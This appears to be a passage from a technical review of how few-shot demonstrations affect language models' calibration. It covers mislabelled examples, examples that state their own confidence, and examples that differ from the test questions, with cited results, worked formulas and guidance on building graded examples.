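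Accuracy below 50% means that a model follows the new rule more often than not, but it doesn't measure how sure the model is. Kossen and colleagues found that large models beat random guessing when scored by the flipped rule, but remained less certain than with ordinary labels. At the longest inputs, LLaMA-2-70B's entropy was higher by 0.17 nats on SST-2 and by 1.00 on AGNews, where the maximum possible entropy is 1.39. The curves had levelled off, so more examples seemed unlikely to close the gap. Telling the models that "negative means positive and positive means negative" sometimes helped with few examples, but not with many.

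An ideal learner's confidence would keep rising. Confidence could plateau if models give less and less weight to older examples, as the coin-flip results in the previous section suggested, because evidence for the new rule would then stop accumulating. The limit may also be lower for some models than for others. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did shift towards rotated sentiment labels in prompts of up to 128 examples, though it needed many more examples than on the study's other tasks.

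Small models remain disputed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions. The paper defines this rate as the share of predictions that equal both the true label and the inverted label:

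$$P\bigl(\hat y=y^{*}\ \text{and}\ \hat y=\phi(y^{*})\bigr).$$

Here ŷ is the prediction, y* is the true label and φ is the rule that inverts it. In these experiments φ changes every label, so no prediction can equal both y* and φ(y*). The rate is therefore always zero, even for a model that has learned the flipped rule perfectly.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on SST-2 was 92.5% with correct examples. With eight flipped examples, it gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the flipped label 52.6%. One flipped example lowered accuracy on the sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. The model seems to have been partway through a change when the experiment stopped at eight examples. The ideal learner above is also at exactly 50% after eight flipped examples, and it goes on to learn the rule.

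With more than two labels, the model also gave answers that matched neither the true label nor the flipped one. On AGNews, 43.9% of its answers were the true label, 20.8% were the flipped label, and 35.3% were something else. This is some evidence of confusion as well as imitation.

Other results on small models are mixed. Wang, Tse and Zhu report that all seven of their models learned flipped labels to some extent. But they measured gains over a prompt with no demonstrations, where a model that knows the ordinary labels would score badly under the flipped rule, so the gains do not prove that the models beat guessing. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone struggled severely on a flipped version of a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, while fine-tuned models did much better.

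### Better answers from the middle layers

A model can retain information about the right answer even when mislabeled examples lead it to give the wrong one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets. They permuted the labels in each prompt so that inputs from the same class always got the same wrong label. The accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels tended to grow with the number of examples. At 40 examples, the gap averaged 28 points for GPT-J, compared with 15 for random labels and 12 when half the labels were correct.

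A transformer processes text in a series of layers and normally computes output probabilities only from the last one. Halawi and colleagues then applied that step to the intermediate layers to get predictions from them too. Up to a certain depth, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. Beyond it, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones.

| GPT-J, average over 14 datasets | Full model | Layers after the 16th switched off |
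|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Permuted labels | 37.4% | 47.7% |

Switching off the later layers recovered about ten points under false labels and lowered performance only slightly under correct ones. The gains were much smaller for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, at 2.7 and 0.9 points. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the researchers traced part of the effect to heads that copy labels from earlier examples of the same class. Removing five of these heads reduced the gap between correct and false labels by an average of 38.9%.

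These percentages are what the paper calls "calibrated accuracy", which measures accuracy after a bias correction of the kind described in the first section, not calibration. For two labels, it is the share of inputs for which the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the whole dataset. If the median probability of "Positive" is 0.7, only reviews with a probability above 0.7 count as "Positive". A model whose probabilities all lie between 0.49 and 0.51 can get the same score as one whose probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99, if both rank the reviews in the same order. The study therefore doesn't show whether the middle layers give better-calibrated confidence as well as better answers.

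### What has been measured, and what has to be inferred

No published study appears to report ECE or stated confidence for prompts with wrong demonstration labels.

| Study | Wrong labels | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Random, partly wrong | Accuracy, F1 |
| Yoo and colleagues | Random, partly wrong | Accuracy, F1 |
| Wei and colleagues | Partly and fully flipped | Accuracy |
| Halawi and colleagues | Permuted, random, half correct | Bias-corrected accuracy |
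| Krishna Kumar | Flipped | Accuracy, agreement with each rule |
| Kossen and colleagues | Random, flipped | Accuracy, log likelihood, entropy |
| Chung and colleagues | Partly flipped | Correlation with entropy |
| Bodner | Partly wrong, concentrated or spread | Accuracy |

Several of these studies include instruction-tuned models, but none reports results for a model that reasons at length before answering. Such a model might flag a wrong label, or it might write a justification for the label and become more confident.

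On a two-label task, if entropy rises while accuracy stays the same, average confidence has usually fallen. This worsens calibration if the model was underconfident, but can improve it if the model was overconfident. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time with 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.04. If a few wrong labels lower its confidence to 95% without changing its accuracy, its ECE falls to zero. If more wrong labels lower its confidence to 91%, its ECE returns to 0.04 because it is now underconfident.

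Something like this happened in an experiment that put wrong labels in a model's training data instead of its prompt. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports both ECE and its direction:

| Random errors in training labels | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
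| 40% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

With 10% wrong labels, ECE was slightly better than with none, but the error had changed direction. The researchers ran each noisy condition once. They also adjusted the model's confidence on data with the same errors, so the shift combines two effects. The result doesn't transfer directly to prompts, where the weights stay fixed, but it shows why a test of wrong labels should report the signed gap as well as ECE.

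A direct test would keep the demonstration inputs and their order fixed and change only the labels: all correct, a quarter wrong, random, and all flipped. It would score the answers against both the true labels and the demonstrated rule. The quarter-wrong condition needs two versions, one with scattered errors and one where all the wrong labels are the same. The next section covers wrong confidence values written into examples.

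### Finding mislabelled examples

The model's probabilities can help find bad labels before they do harm. One can check each demonstration by putting the others in the prompt, presenting its input as the question, and reading the probability the model gives its label. With 16 demonstrations, this takes 16 prompts. Shuffling the others and averaging the probabilities reduces the effect of order. The one-pass method gives a rougher check without extra computation, but the earliest examples have little context before them.

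How low a probability is suspicious depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose there are two labels, a share ε of them is wrong, and the model gives the label in question a calibrated probability q of being the true one. If mistakes are unrelated to how hard an example is, then

$$P(\text{label is wrong})=\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,(1-q)+(1-\varepsilon)\,q}.$$

A label is more likely to be wrong than right only when q, the probability the model gives it, is smaller than ε, the share of labels that are wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a label given 0.20 has a 17% chance of being wrong, and one given 0.02 has a 72% chance. The check depends on the model's calibration, so if the model is overconfident and its 0.02 should have been 0.10, the chance of a mistake is only 32%. Using the probabilities to decide which labels a person should check first is safer than deleting examples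 automatically.

When a label is uncertain, leaving the example out is usually better than keeping it. In Bodner's tests, deleting correct examples lost 13.1 fewer points than mislabelling them. But checking a small part of a large pool helps little. With 30% of a pool mislabelled, checking a random tenth of it recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 points lost, about as much as expected from fixing a tenth of the errors. Checking the most frequently retrieved tenth recovered 1.0 points.

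*TraceICL* (2026) proposes keeping every example but giving less influence to those whose answers a smaller model finds improbable, because discarding them would bias the selection. A low probability has other causes besides a wrong label, however, and some kinds of wrong label don't produce one:

- **The example is correct but unusual.** A sarcastic review may have a low-probability label and still be the most useful example in the set. Bodner found that dropping examples the model disagreed with did not help. The converse also holds: Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that some correctly labelled examples lower accuracy.
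- **The labels follow a private rule.** If "urgent" has an in-house meaning, the model may dispute exactly the examples that teach it.
- **The model made the same mistake.** When a model labelled the pool, that model and similar ones will often give its errors a high probability. A different model or a person is a better check.
- **The answer is free text.** Token-level confidence depends on the wording, so the check works best with a fixed list of labels.
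- **Most of the other labels are wrong in the same way.** After 100 flipped examples, the ideal learner gives a correct label a probability of 0.08, so the few correct examples look like the mistakes. Repeating the check with no demonstrations in the prompt helps here, as long as the model already knows the task. If the model then disputes most of the set, either the labels are systematically wrong or the task isn't the one the model assumes.

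## When examples show a confidence of their own

An example can include a confidence level as well as an answer. The model may learn how confidence should vary from question to question, or it may just copy the number. Like the wrong labels in the previous section, a badly chosen confidence level can mislead the model, even when the answer is right.

### Three prompts for one question

Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest day (Jupiter) and wants the model to state its confidence. People who write examples by hand tend to choose questions they can answer, so every example may state the same high confidence:

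```
Capital of Australia?               Answer: Canberra       Confidence: 95%
Year of the first Tour de France?   Answer: 1903           Confidence: 95%
Author of Middlemarch?              Answer: George Eliot   Confidence: 95%
Planet with the shortest day?       Answer:
```

A graded prompt uses the model's own answers and takes each confidence from the model's measured accuracy on similar questions. Suppose the model gets 95% of capitals right, 80% of authors and 40% of sporting dates:

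```
Capital of Australia?               Answer: Canberra       Confidence: 95%
Year of the first Tour de France?   Answer: 1905           Confidence: 40%
Author of Middlemarch?              Answer: George Eliot   Confidence: 80%
Planet with the shortest day?       Answer:
```

The first Tour took place in 1903, so the model's answer was wrong, and the prompt keeps it. A prompt can also show the model working through its doubts:

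```
Year of the first Tour de France?
Reasoning: Maybe 1905? That could be a later race. A newspaper started
the Tour to win readers, and I think that was in 1903.
Answer: 1903   Confidence: 65%
Planet with the shortest day?
Reasoning:
```

The all-95% prompt can teach the model only that "95%" follows an answer. The graded prompt shows confidence varying with the kind of question, although the three examples also fit many other rules. The last prompt shows a procedure in which the model considers alternatives before choosing an answer and a number.

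### What copying would cost

Take a model that is right 70% of the time. The table shows how its stated confidence would score in four invented cases.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 50%, at random | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 50%, each matching its accuracy | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

When a model with accuracy a gives every answer the same confidence c, its Brier score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². If its accuracy is 70% and it gives every answer 95% confidence, the score is 0.21 + 0.0625. If it copies 70% from the examples instead, the calibration error disappears, but discrimination stays at chance because every answer still has the same confidence. A fall in ECE after adding examples may therefore mean only that the model copied a confidence closer to its accuracy.

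The third row shows what happens if the model copies varied numbers without regard to its answers. Its confidences look more informative than a constant 95%, but they don't indicate which answers are right. This shows up in AUROC but not in the range of stated values.

Some evidence suggests that models copy the confidence levels they are shown. GPT-3 tended to mimic the last confidence level in a fixed set of examples (see the first section). Lin and colleagues also suspected that their fine-tuned GPT-3 would state a percentage such as 96% only if that exact number had appeared in training.

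Other models hardly responded to the numbers in their prompt. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used two fake few-shot examples. One reads "This is a question", lists options such as "first answer" and "second answer", and ends with answer (D) and a confidence of 0.4. The other has a confidence of 0.7. Changing these answers and confidences barely changed the confidences that the models generated. GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions, although neither example contained that number.

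The same study shows that a nearly constant confidence isn't proof of copying. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had an AUROC of 0.500, the score that identical confidences produce, on most of the twelve test sets. On abstract algebra it was right 30% of the time and had an ECE of 0.625, so its average confidence was probably about 0.93, far above both values in the prompt.

Placeholders show the format without indicating how hard the questions are. Shrivastava and colleagues chose them because real examples could bias the confidences, so their result doesn't show how models respond to real examples. Format-only examples are still used. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which trains models to state better confidences, gives the models a single line with a confidence of 0.83 and no question.

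To check for copying, one can lower every confidence in the examples by 20 points and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model's average confidence falls by 10 points, half of the change has carried over. Some movement is desirable, since the examples are meant to give the model information about its accuracy. But if the average moves while AUROC stays near 0.5, the model is probably copying the examples' confidence level without judging its own answers.

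### GPT-3 with up to 50 graded examples

Lin and colleagues ran an early few-shot test of graded examples on arithmetic. They grouped addition and subtraction problems by type and difficulty, had GPT-3 answer 100 from each group, and used its accuracy on each group as the confidence for every example from that group. They put 1 to 50 of these examples before each test question, with a new random draw each time. The test questions involved multiplication and division, or had several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208.

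Their published five-shot prompt contains four right answers and one wrong one:

| Problem | GPT-3's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Round 57,368 to the nearest 100 | 57,400 | 19% |
| 7 less than 58 | 51 | 44% |
| 877 + 47 | 924 | 59% |
| 517 − 898 | −381 | 67% |
| 247 less than 4,895 | 2,352 (wrong) | 0% |

The right answer to the rounding problem has a confidence of only 19% because GPT-3 usually failed at that kind of problem. The researchers acknowledge that this method can give too low a confidence to an easy problem, such as 10 × 10, that belongs to a hard group.

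With few examples, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated. Its calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of a version fine-tuned on more than 2,500 examples. The evidence is a set of calibration curves, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to judge.

The fine-tuned model is a demanding comparison for the 50-shot result on only one of the two test sets. On questions with several correct answers, its Brier score was 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155 and the constant scored 0.153. The 50-shot result is therefore good evidence that examples can teach useful confidences on the first set, but weaker evidence on the second.

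The researchers also read the few-shot confidences in a way that many users can't, by averaging the values of GPT-3's five most likely tokens, weighted by probability. If the model gives "90%" a probability of 0.5, "70%" 0.3 and "40%" 0.2, the weighted average is 74%, while a user who sees only the most likely output gets 90%. The researchers report that the two methods differ more when there are few examples, so someone who sees only the text may need more examples than the researchers did.

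### Examples for P(True), and the share that are "True"

Each example for P(True) shows a proposed answer with the verdict "True" or "False". Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) typically stayed near 50% without examples but was reasonably well calibrated with 20. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

They also tried a fixed prompt with six examples, three "True" and three "False". In their best-performing version, the model saw five of its own sampled answers to a question before judging one of them. With those samples shown, 20 examples gave a better Brier score than the fixed prompt on every task. On code and GSM8K, however, the answers with P(True) above 0.5 seemed to be more accurate as a set with the fixed prompt. The researchers suggest this may be due to the length of the answers in these tasks.

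Bayes' rule offers one explanation for why calibration could improve without better discrimination. Suppose the model treats the share of "True" among the examples as the chance that any answer is right, before it looks at the answer itself. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{False})}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times L,$$

where s is that share, and L is how many times likelier the model would be to see such an answer if it were right than if it were wrong. If 80% of the model's answers are in fact right, a balanced set of examples makes P(True) too low:

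| Evidence from the answer | P(True), half of examples "True" | P(True), 80% of examples "True" |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| L = 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| L = 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Changing the share of "True" examples multiplies the odds for every answer by the same factor, here 4. The answers keep their order, so AUROC stays the same while calibration changes. Real models may not follow this pattern exactly. A direct test would vary the share of "True" while keeping the number of examples fixed.

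Until there is such a test, the share of "True" labels should roughly match the model's accuracy on the questions it will judge. Equal numbers of each label, though often sensible for classification, would be wrong here unless the model is right about half the time. Examples drawn at random from the model's own answers match its accuracy on average, but small sets vary. If the model is 80% accurate, 20 random examples will usually contain 14 to 18 "True" labels, so it is safer to draw 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones.

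### Three examples in newer models

As the first section mentioned, three examples improved stated confidence on GSM8K but not on TriviaQA in the February 2026 study *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. The study asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, without showing it an answer to judge. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to the question and compared the stated confidence with the share that were correct. Their Brier score is the average of

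$$(\text{stated confidence}-\text{share of sampled answers correct})^2.$$

This score can reach zero even when the model is often wrong. If the model gets a question right in 70 of 100 attempts, a confidence of 70% scores zero, whereas the ordinary Brier score would average 0.21 over those attempts. The two scores are therefore not comparable.

| Brier score | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples |
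|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.2717 | 0.2802 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.2459 | 0.2724 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.1204 | 0.1217 |

The examples may have raised confidence on both tasks, which could explain the split between arithmetic and trivia. Higher confidence would do little harm on GSM8K, where the models were right 93% to 96% of the time, but more harm on TriviaQA, where they were right only 49% to 65% of the time. The study's account of this experiment doesn't include the confidences given in the examples, so this is a guess.

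Olmo and Qwen3 scored poorly on trivia in absolute terms. With or without examples, each would have scored better by giving every question a confidence equal to its average accuracy, a. Its score would then have been the variance of its accuracy across questions, which can't exceed a(1 − a). That limit is 0.250 for Olmo and 0.239 for Qwen3, and both models' actual scores were worse.

Three examples may be too few to show which questions are hard. That would fit the GPT-3 result, in which calibration began to improve only with 25 examples. But the two studies used different models, tasks and scores, so the comparison is only rough.

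### Examples that work through their doubts

Three examples made a much larger difference when they contained exploratory reasoning, in which a model considers alternatives, checks them and sometimes backtracks. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) took three samples of such reasoning from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and put them in the prompts of three models that don't normally reason this way. NonambigQA consists of factual questions with one clear reading.

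| Without → with the examples | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 0.709 → 0.709 | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.192 → 0.167 | 0.714 → 0.784 |
| GLM-4-32B, TriviaQA | 0.783 → 0.800 | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.180 → 0.126 | 0.631 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE-32B, TriviaQA | 0.728 → 0.708 | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.183 → 0.165 | 0.712 → 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, NonambigQA | 0.511 → 0.481 | 0.309 → 0.269 | 0.321 → 0.290 | 0.658 → 0.696 |
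| GLM-4-32B, NonambigQA | 0.596 → 0.622 | 0.338 → 0.126 | 0.347 → 0.218 | 0.573 → 0.715 |
| EXAONE-32B, NonambigQA | 0.519 → 0.500 | 0.326 → 0.279 | 0.331 → 0.282 | 0.670 → 0.759 |

All three confidence scores improved for every model on both datasets, while accuracy changed by no more than three points. The rise in AUROC matters most, because a model could have reduced its ECE by copying a single lower number, but that would not have separated right answers from wrong ones. Two models still had an ECE above 0.26 on NonambigQA.

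To test which parts of the reasoning matter, the researchers edited what R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written for each question, then asked the model again for an answer and a confidence level.

| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
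| Without exploration and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident but better at ranking its answers. Almost all its stated confidences were then 95% or 65%, and it was generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Removing the exploration of alternatives made all three scores worse. This suggests that hedging phrases mainly affect how confident the model is, while exploring alternatives also helps it tell right answers from wrong ones. But the edits were to the model's reasoning about the test question, so they don't show what the same edits would do to examples.

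Reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. When Shrivastava and colleagues asked models to reason about their confidence before stating it, an initial analysis suggested that the reasoning often justified wrong answers and made overconfidence worse. Written explanations also came with overconfidence in the LLaMA experiments, though there it was measured at the token level. Examples that explain only why the chosen answer is right may encourage models to justify wrong answers. Examples that also explain why an alternative was rejected are probably better.

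Length alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Yoon and colleagues found that forcing reasoning models to think longer did not reliably improve their calibration. These examples are mainly useful with models that otherwise answer quickly, and they lengthen both the prompt and the answers.

### Confident, hedged and "I don't know" examples

Few studies directly compare confident and hedged examples. The closest is *Navigating the Grey Area*, by Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023). In preliminary experiments, they gave a GPT-3 model about 50 examples that added "I'm sure" to answers above a confidence threshold, or a hedge to answers below one. Methods that had worked for numerical confidence did not transfer well to words. The hedges were slightly better calibrated than the expressions of certainty.

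In their main experiments, they used no examples and placed one of 50 phrases between a question and the model's answer. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3's accuracy averaged 47% after phrases that weaken a claim and 40% after phrases that strengthen it. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

Token-level confidence moved slightly the other way. On TriviaQA, GPT-3's correct answers had an average probability of 53% after weakening phrases and 55% after strengthening ones. Two of the other three datasets showed the same pattern. The model also seemed to make little use of numbers as statements of confidence. After "I'm 90% sure it's", it answered 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly.

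These results give no reason to expect that confident wording in examples will improve the answers. Its effect on stated confidence has to be inferred from the evidence on copying. If every example includes "I'm certain", the model may copy the phrase whether or not its answer is right. Examples that all hedge have the same weakness, because a phrase attached to every answer can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Hedged examples might still lower the ECE of an overconfident model, as copying 70% did in the table above.

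Phrases also need an agreed numerical meaning before anyone can score them. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to express five levels of confidence, and found that arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest". Their training tied each name to a range of accuracies. Examples in a prompt can give "fairly sure" a numerical meaning in the same way if they attach it only to kinds of answers that are right about 70% of the time.

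"I don't know" examples raise a separate problem because they can change which questions the model answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 700 right, for an ECE of 0.10. With "I don't know" examples in the prompt, it declines 300 questions, half of which it would have got right. It now gets 550 of the remaining 700 right, or 79%, and its ECE falls to 0.01 although its confidence in each answer is still 80%. A fair test should therefore count how many questions the model declined and how many of those it would have got right. It should also vary the share of "I don't know" examples, since the model may copy that share too.

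### Building graded examples

The best-supported approach is to build the examples from the model's own answers, including its mistakes, and to base the stated confidences on its measured accuracy. A person's confidence in the correct answer is weak evidence of how often the model gets such questions right.

1. **Collect the model's answers.** Use questions of the kind it will face, and keep them out of the final test. The next section covers examples that are easier than the test questions.
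2. **Group the questions before scoring them.** Topic, length and type of problem are possible groups. Accuracy on 25 questions has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, and on 100 questions up to 5.
3. **Use each group's accuracy as the confidence.** Don't write 100% beside every right answer and 0% beside every wrong one. The model would then see only extreme values, although it can rarely be that sure of a new answer.
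4. **Draw examples at random within each group.** Include wrong answers about as often as they occur. A set chosen for its interesting mistakes would make the model look worse than it is.
5. **Shuffle the order, or draw new examples for each question.** This prevents one confidence from always coming last.

Wrong answers in the examples could also make the model's new answers worse, as described in the previous section. Using two prompts is one way to avoid this. The model first answers the question using a prompt with correct demonstrations. It then gets a second prompt containing the graded examples, followed by the question and that answer, and gives only its confidence.

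*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on four models, including o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and stated its confidence. The prompt for later questions showed every round, with the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and a score. A correct answer at 90% confidence earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, the figures were 60 and 187. The prompt also indicated whether the model had been overconfident so far.

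| Average of four models and three tasks | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Replay only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The replay alone helped modestly. Reasoning helped more, though much of that gain came with higher accuracy. Adding the replay to the reasoning lowered ECE further but slightly lowered AUROC, which suggests the replay mainly corrected the general level of confidence.

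The replay shows the confidence the model originally stated, which may have been far too high, and leaves the model to work out the correction from the results. The graded examples used with GPT-3 give the corrected number directly. Fang and colleagues did not compare the two, but showing the corrected number seems safer for a model that tends to copy.

Two controls show whether graded examples have taught the model anything beyond an average. One gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's measured accuracy, and needs no examples. The other uses the same examples with their confidences shuffled. If the shuffled version scores as well as the original, the model has learned only a general level of confidence or a set of numbers to choose from. If the original has a clearly higher AUROC and a lower Brier score, matching each example with its own confidence has helped.

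## When examples differ from the questions that follow

People who write prompts often have labelled examples that differ from the questions their system will face. They may have film reviews when they need to sort restaurant reviews, or last year's messages when this year's contain more fraud. Examples can differ in four main ways, and each should affect the model's confidence differently.

| What differs | Example | Expected effect on confidence |
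|---|---|---|
| Label balance | 80% of the examples are positive, but only half of the questions are | Too high for the common label, too low for the rare one |
| Subject or style | Film reviews as examples, restaurant reviews as questions | Little change if the same labelling rule works for both, otherwise a pull towards labels that fit the examples' subject |
| Difficulty | Clear-cut examples, ambiguous questions | Too high if the examples are easier, too low if they are harder |
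| Task | Grammar judgements as examples, emotions as questions | Lower if the examples leave the model unsure what to do, high and often wrong if it follows their rule |

Real cases often combine these. Examples in another language change the style, and may also be easier or harder for the model.

### What a skewed set of labels does

Suppose a model takes the share of positive examples, s, as the base rate, while the true share among the questions is t. If p is the correct probability that a review is positive, the model's probability p′ follows from

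$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s/(1-s)}{t/(1-t)}.$$

With s = 0.8 and t = 0.5, the odds of "Positive" are four times too high for every review. The table shows the effect on an invented test set in which five kinds of review are equally common.

| Correct probability of "Positive" | After skewed examples | Answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | Positive | 0.97 | 0.90 |
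| 0.70 | 0.90 | Positive | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | Positive | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | Positive | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | Negative | 0.69 | 0.90 |

With the correct probabilities, accuracy would be 74% and ECE zero. The skewed examples lower accuracy to 66% and raise ECE to 0.22. The model is overconfident when it answers "Positive" and underconfident when it answers "Negative", so lowering its confidence in every answer would not fix the problem.

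Using equal numbers of each label can also cause miscalibration. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024), a theoretical study, finds that performance on a class drops significantly when it has far fewer examples than the other, and recommends balancing the examples for tasks such as fraud detection. Balancing may help the model find fraud, but it can also inflate the probability of fraud that the model gives. For instance, half of the examples might be fraudulent when only 1% of real messages are. If the model uses the examples' share as the base rate, a message that it gives a 90% chance of being fraud should get about 8%.

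### Balance and order in real models

Real models react to label balance, but less neatly than this. Zhao and colleagues gave a small GPT-3 model four SST-2 examples with different label mixes and orders. The model strongly favoured the more common label, but the order could matter more. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of a balanced test set.

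The same thing happened when the answers were facts instead of labels. Half of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four answers in its examples, although one of those four was correct for only a quarter of the questions. GPT-3 gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the last example's answer 16.1 points too often.

Newer models can show the opposite bias. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) added single examples to fixed prompts for Qwen2.5 models and measured how the overall probability of each label changed. They found an "anti-recency" bias, a shift away from the label of the most recent example. On MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, this bias faded as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20. The experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so it is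 unclear why their results were opposite, and it is safer to measure the direction of an order effect before relying on it.

Tan and colleagues also found that an example changed the label probabilities more when the model had given that example's label a low probability. The effect of a set of examples therefore depends on more than how many have each label.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* suggests that much of the damage is a shift, like the one in the table, that leaves the order of the reviews unchanged. The study gave GPT2-XL four SST-2 examples in many combinations. The model's average F1 rarely reached 0.8, but its AUROC was typically above 0.95. AUROC here measures how well the probabilities rank positive reviews above negative ones, not right answers above wrong ones.

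If the model ranks the reviews well, a better cut-off could correct many of its answers, but removing the shift might still leave it miscalibrated. Squaring the odds for every review would also preserve the ranking, but it would turn a confidence of 0.80 into 0.94.

### Subject, style and similar examples

The subject of the examples can skew the probabilities even when the labels are balanced. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J four sets of news examples. Each set had the same labels in the same order, but its articles leaned towards one subject. An article labelled "Sports", for example, might be about a football club's television revenue.

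| Average probability, by the examples' subject | World | Sports | Business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sports | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Business | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Technology | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The test set had 25 articles for each label, so a calibrated model would average 0.25 in every column. Each label got its highest average when the examples leaned towards that subject. The study used only one set of examples per subject, so some of the differences may come from the particular examples. The effect may be weaker when the subject doesn't suggest a label, as with film and restaurant reviews.

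The best ECE measurements come from Dhar and colleagues, who compared examples drawn at random with examples chosen for their similarity to each question. On a scale of 100, similar examples lowered average ECE from 25.7 to 18.3 for Phi-4-mini-instruct, from 20.9 to 18.0 for Gemma-4-E4B, from 10.2 to 8.3 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 12.2 to 10.2 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both kinds of examples came from the same dataset as the questions, so the results don't show how much calibration worsens when examples come from a different dataset.

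Grouping the Phi results by number of labels shows where most of the improvement came from.

| Phi-4-mini-instruct, random → similar examples | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks with 15 to 60 labels | 49% → 74% | 30.2 → 15.0 |
| Five tasks with 2 to 5 labels | 65% → 67% | 23.0 → 20.3 |
| All eight tasks | 59% → 70% | 25.7 → 18.3 |

Ten random examples can show at most ten of 60 labels, so the correct label is often missing. Examples similar to the question are more likely to include it.

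Phi's ECE probably fell with similar examples because its accuracy rose more than its confidence did, not because it became more cautious. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 59 + 26 = 85% with random examples and 70 + 18 = 88% with similar ones.

Similarity made calibration worse on the task of deciding whether an Amazon review describes something that did not happen, as in "I wish I would have loved this one". ECE rose from 14.2 to 18.9 for Gemma, from 15.3 to 17.1 for Phi and from 7.8 to 9.3 for Gemini. Only Qwen's ECE fell, and the drop was slight. Gemma's Brier score also worsened, from 0.253 to 0.366.

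This may be because the similarity measure finds reviews of similar products, while the right answer depends on a grammatical construction. Elsewhere in the paper, Dhar and colleagues suspect that high similarity scores often reflect superficial resemblance. Near-copies could also inflate confidence if the model treats each one as separate evidence. Similar examples are a good default when there are many labels, but with only a few labels they need testing against random examples.

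### Correcting a label bias

If the model's bias towards each label is known, a correction can divide it out:

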